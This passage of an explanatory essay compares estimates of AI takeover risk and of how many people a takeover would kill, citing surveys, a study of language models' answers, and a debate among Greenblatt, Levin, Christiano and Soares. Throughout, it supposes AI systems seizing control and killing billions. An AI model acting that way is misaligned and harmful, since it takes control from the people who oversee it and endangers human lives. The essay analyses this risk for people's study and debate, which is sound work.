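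Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the general question from the researchers' survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasts. As Kauk says, the models' answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

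None of these surveys asked for the probability of extinction given a takeover, which is where Greenblatt, Levin and Yudkowsky disagree.

### Does the difference matter?

Greenblatt thinks that, on typical views, people should act much the same whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. Christiano made a similar point in the 2023 thread. He considers a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of billions of deaths unacceptably high, and he also cares about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, which a takeover might prevent even if nobody died.

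If the chance of an AI takeover is 22%, as Christiano estimates, then Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would kill 50% of people on average implies about 0.9 billion expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Levin's estimate of 89% implies about 1.6 billion. Either figure would justify enormous efforts at prevention, and the difference between them is smaller than the uncertainty about whether a takeover will happen at all.

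The difference can still matter when preventing a takeover means giving something up. Suppose, with invented figures, that postponing advanced AI would lower the chance of a takeover by five percentage points but lead to 300 million deaths that AI-designed medicines could have prevented. The delay would prevent an average of 200 million takeover deaths under Greenblatt's estimate of the death toll and 356 million under Levin's. Someone who counted only people now alive should therefore oppose the delay if they accepted Greenblatt's estimate and support it if they accepted Levin's. Someone who gave great weight to all future generations might support it under either estimate.

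The likelihood of survivors also affects which precautions are worth taking. Measures that would reduce deaths without preventing a takeover are worth much more if a takeover is likely to leave survivors than if everyone will die regardless.

The strongest disagreement in the 2023 thread was about honesty. The commenter who thought that people care far more about their families' survival than about distant galaxies also argued that saying an AI will almost certainly kill everyone is deceptive if it is false. The commenter's reason was that it frightens people into supporting a cause whose leaders mainly care about something else. The commenter compared it to a climate activist falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.

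Greenblatt did not understand why Soares insisted on literal extinction. He thought extinction depended on details of the future that are very hard to predict, and that takeover was frightening enough without it. Another participant replied that newcomers often get stuck on this point, so it is worth explaining simply.

Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, since his post covered only indifferent AIs. He also thought most people would find, if they reflected, that they don't care mainly about themselves and their families. He may be right, but people have to use their current values to decide which risks to accept, and many would want to know whether their children would live.

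He had a better answer about unusual forms of survival, such as aliens reviving people from stored records. Many people believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers, so he saw no need to mention such possibilities every time he said that people would die. This is fair, but it doesn't cover people who go on living on Earth under an AI's rule.
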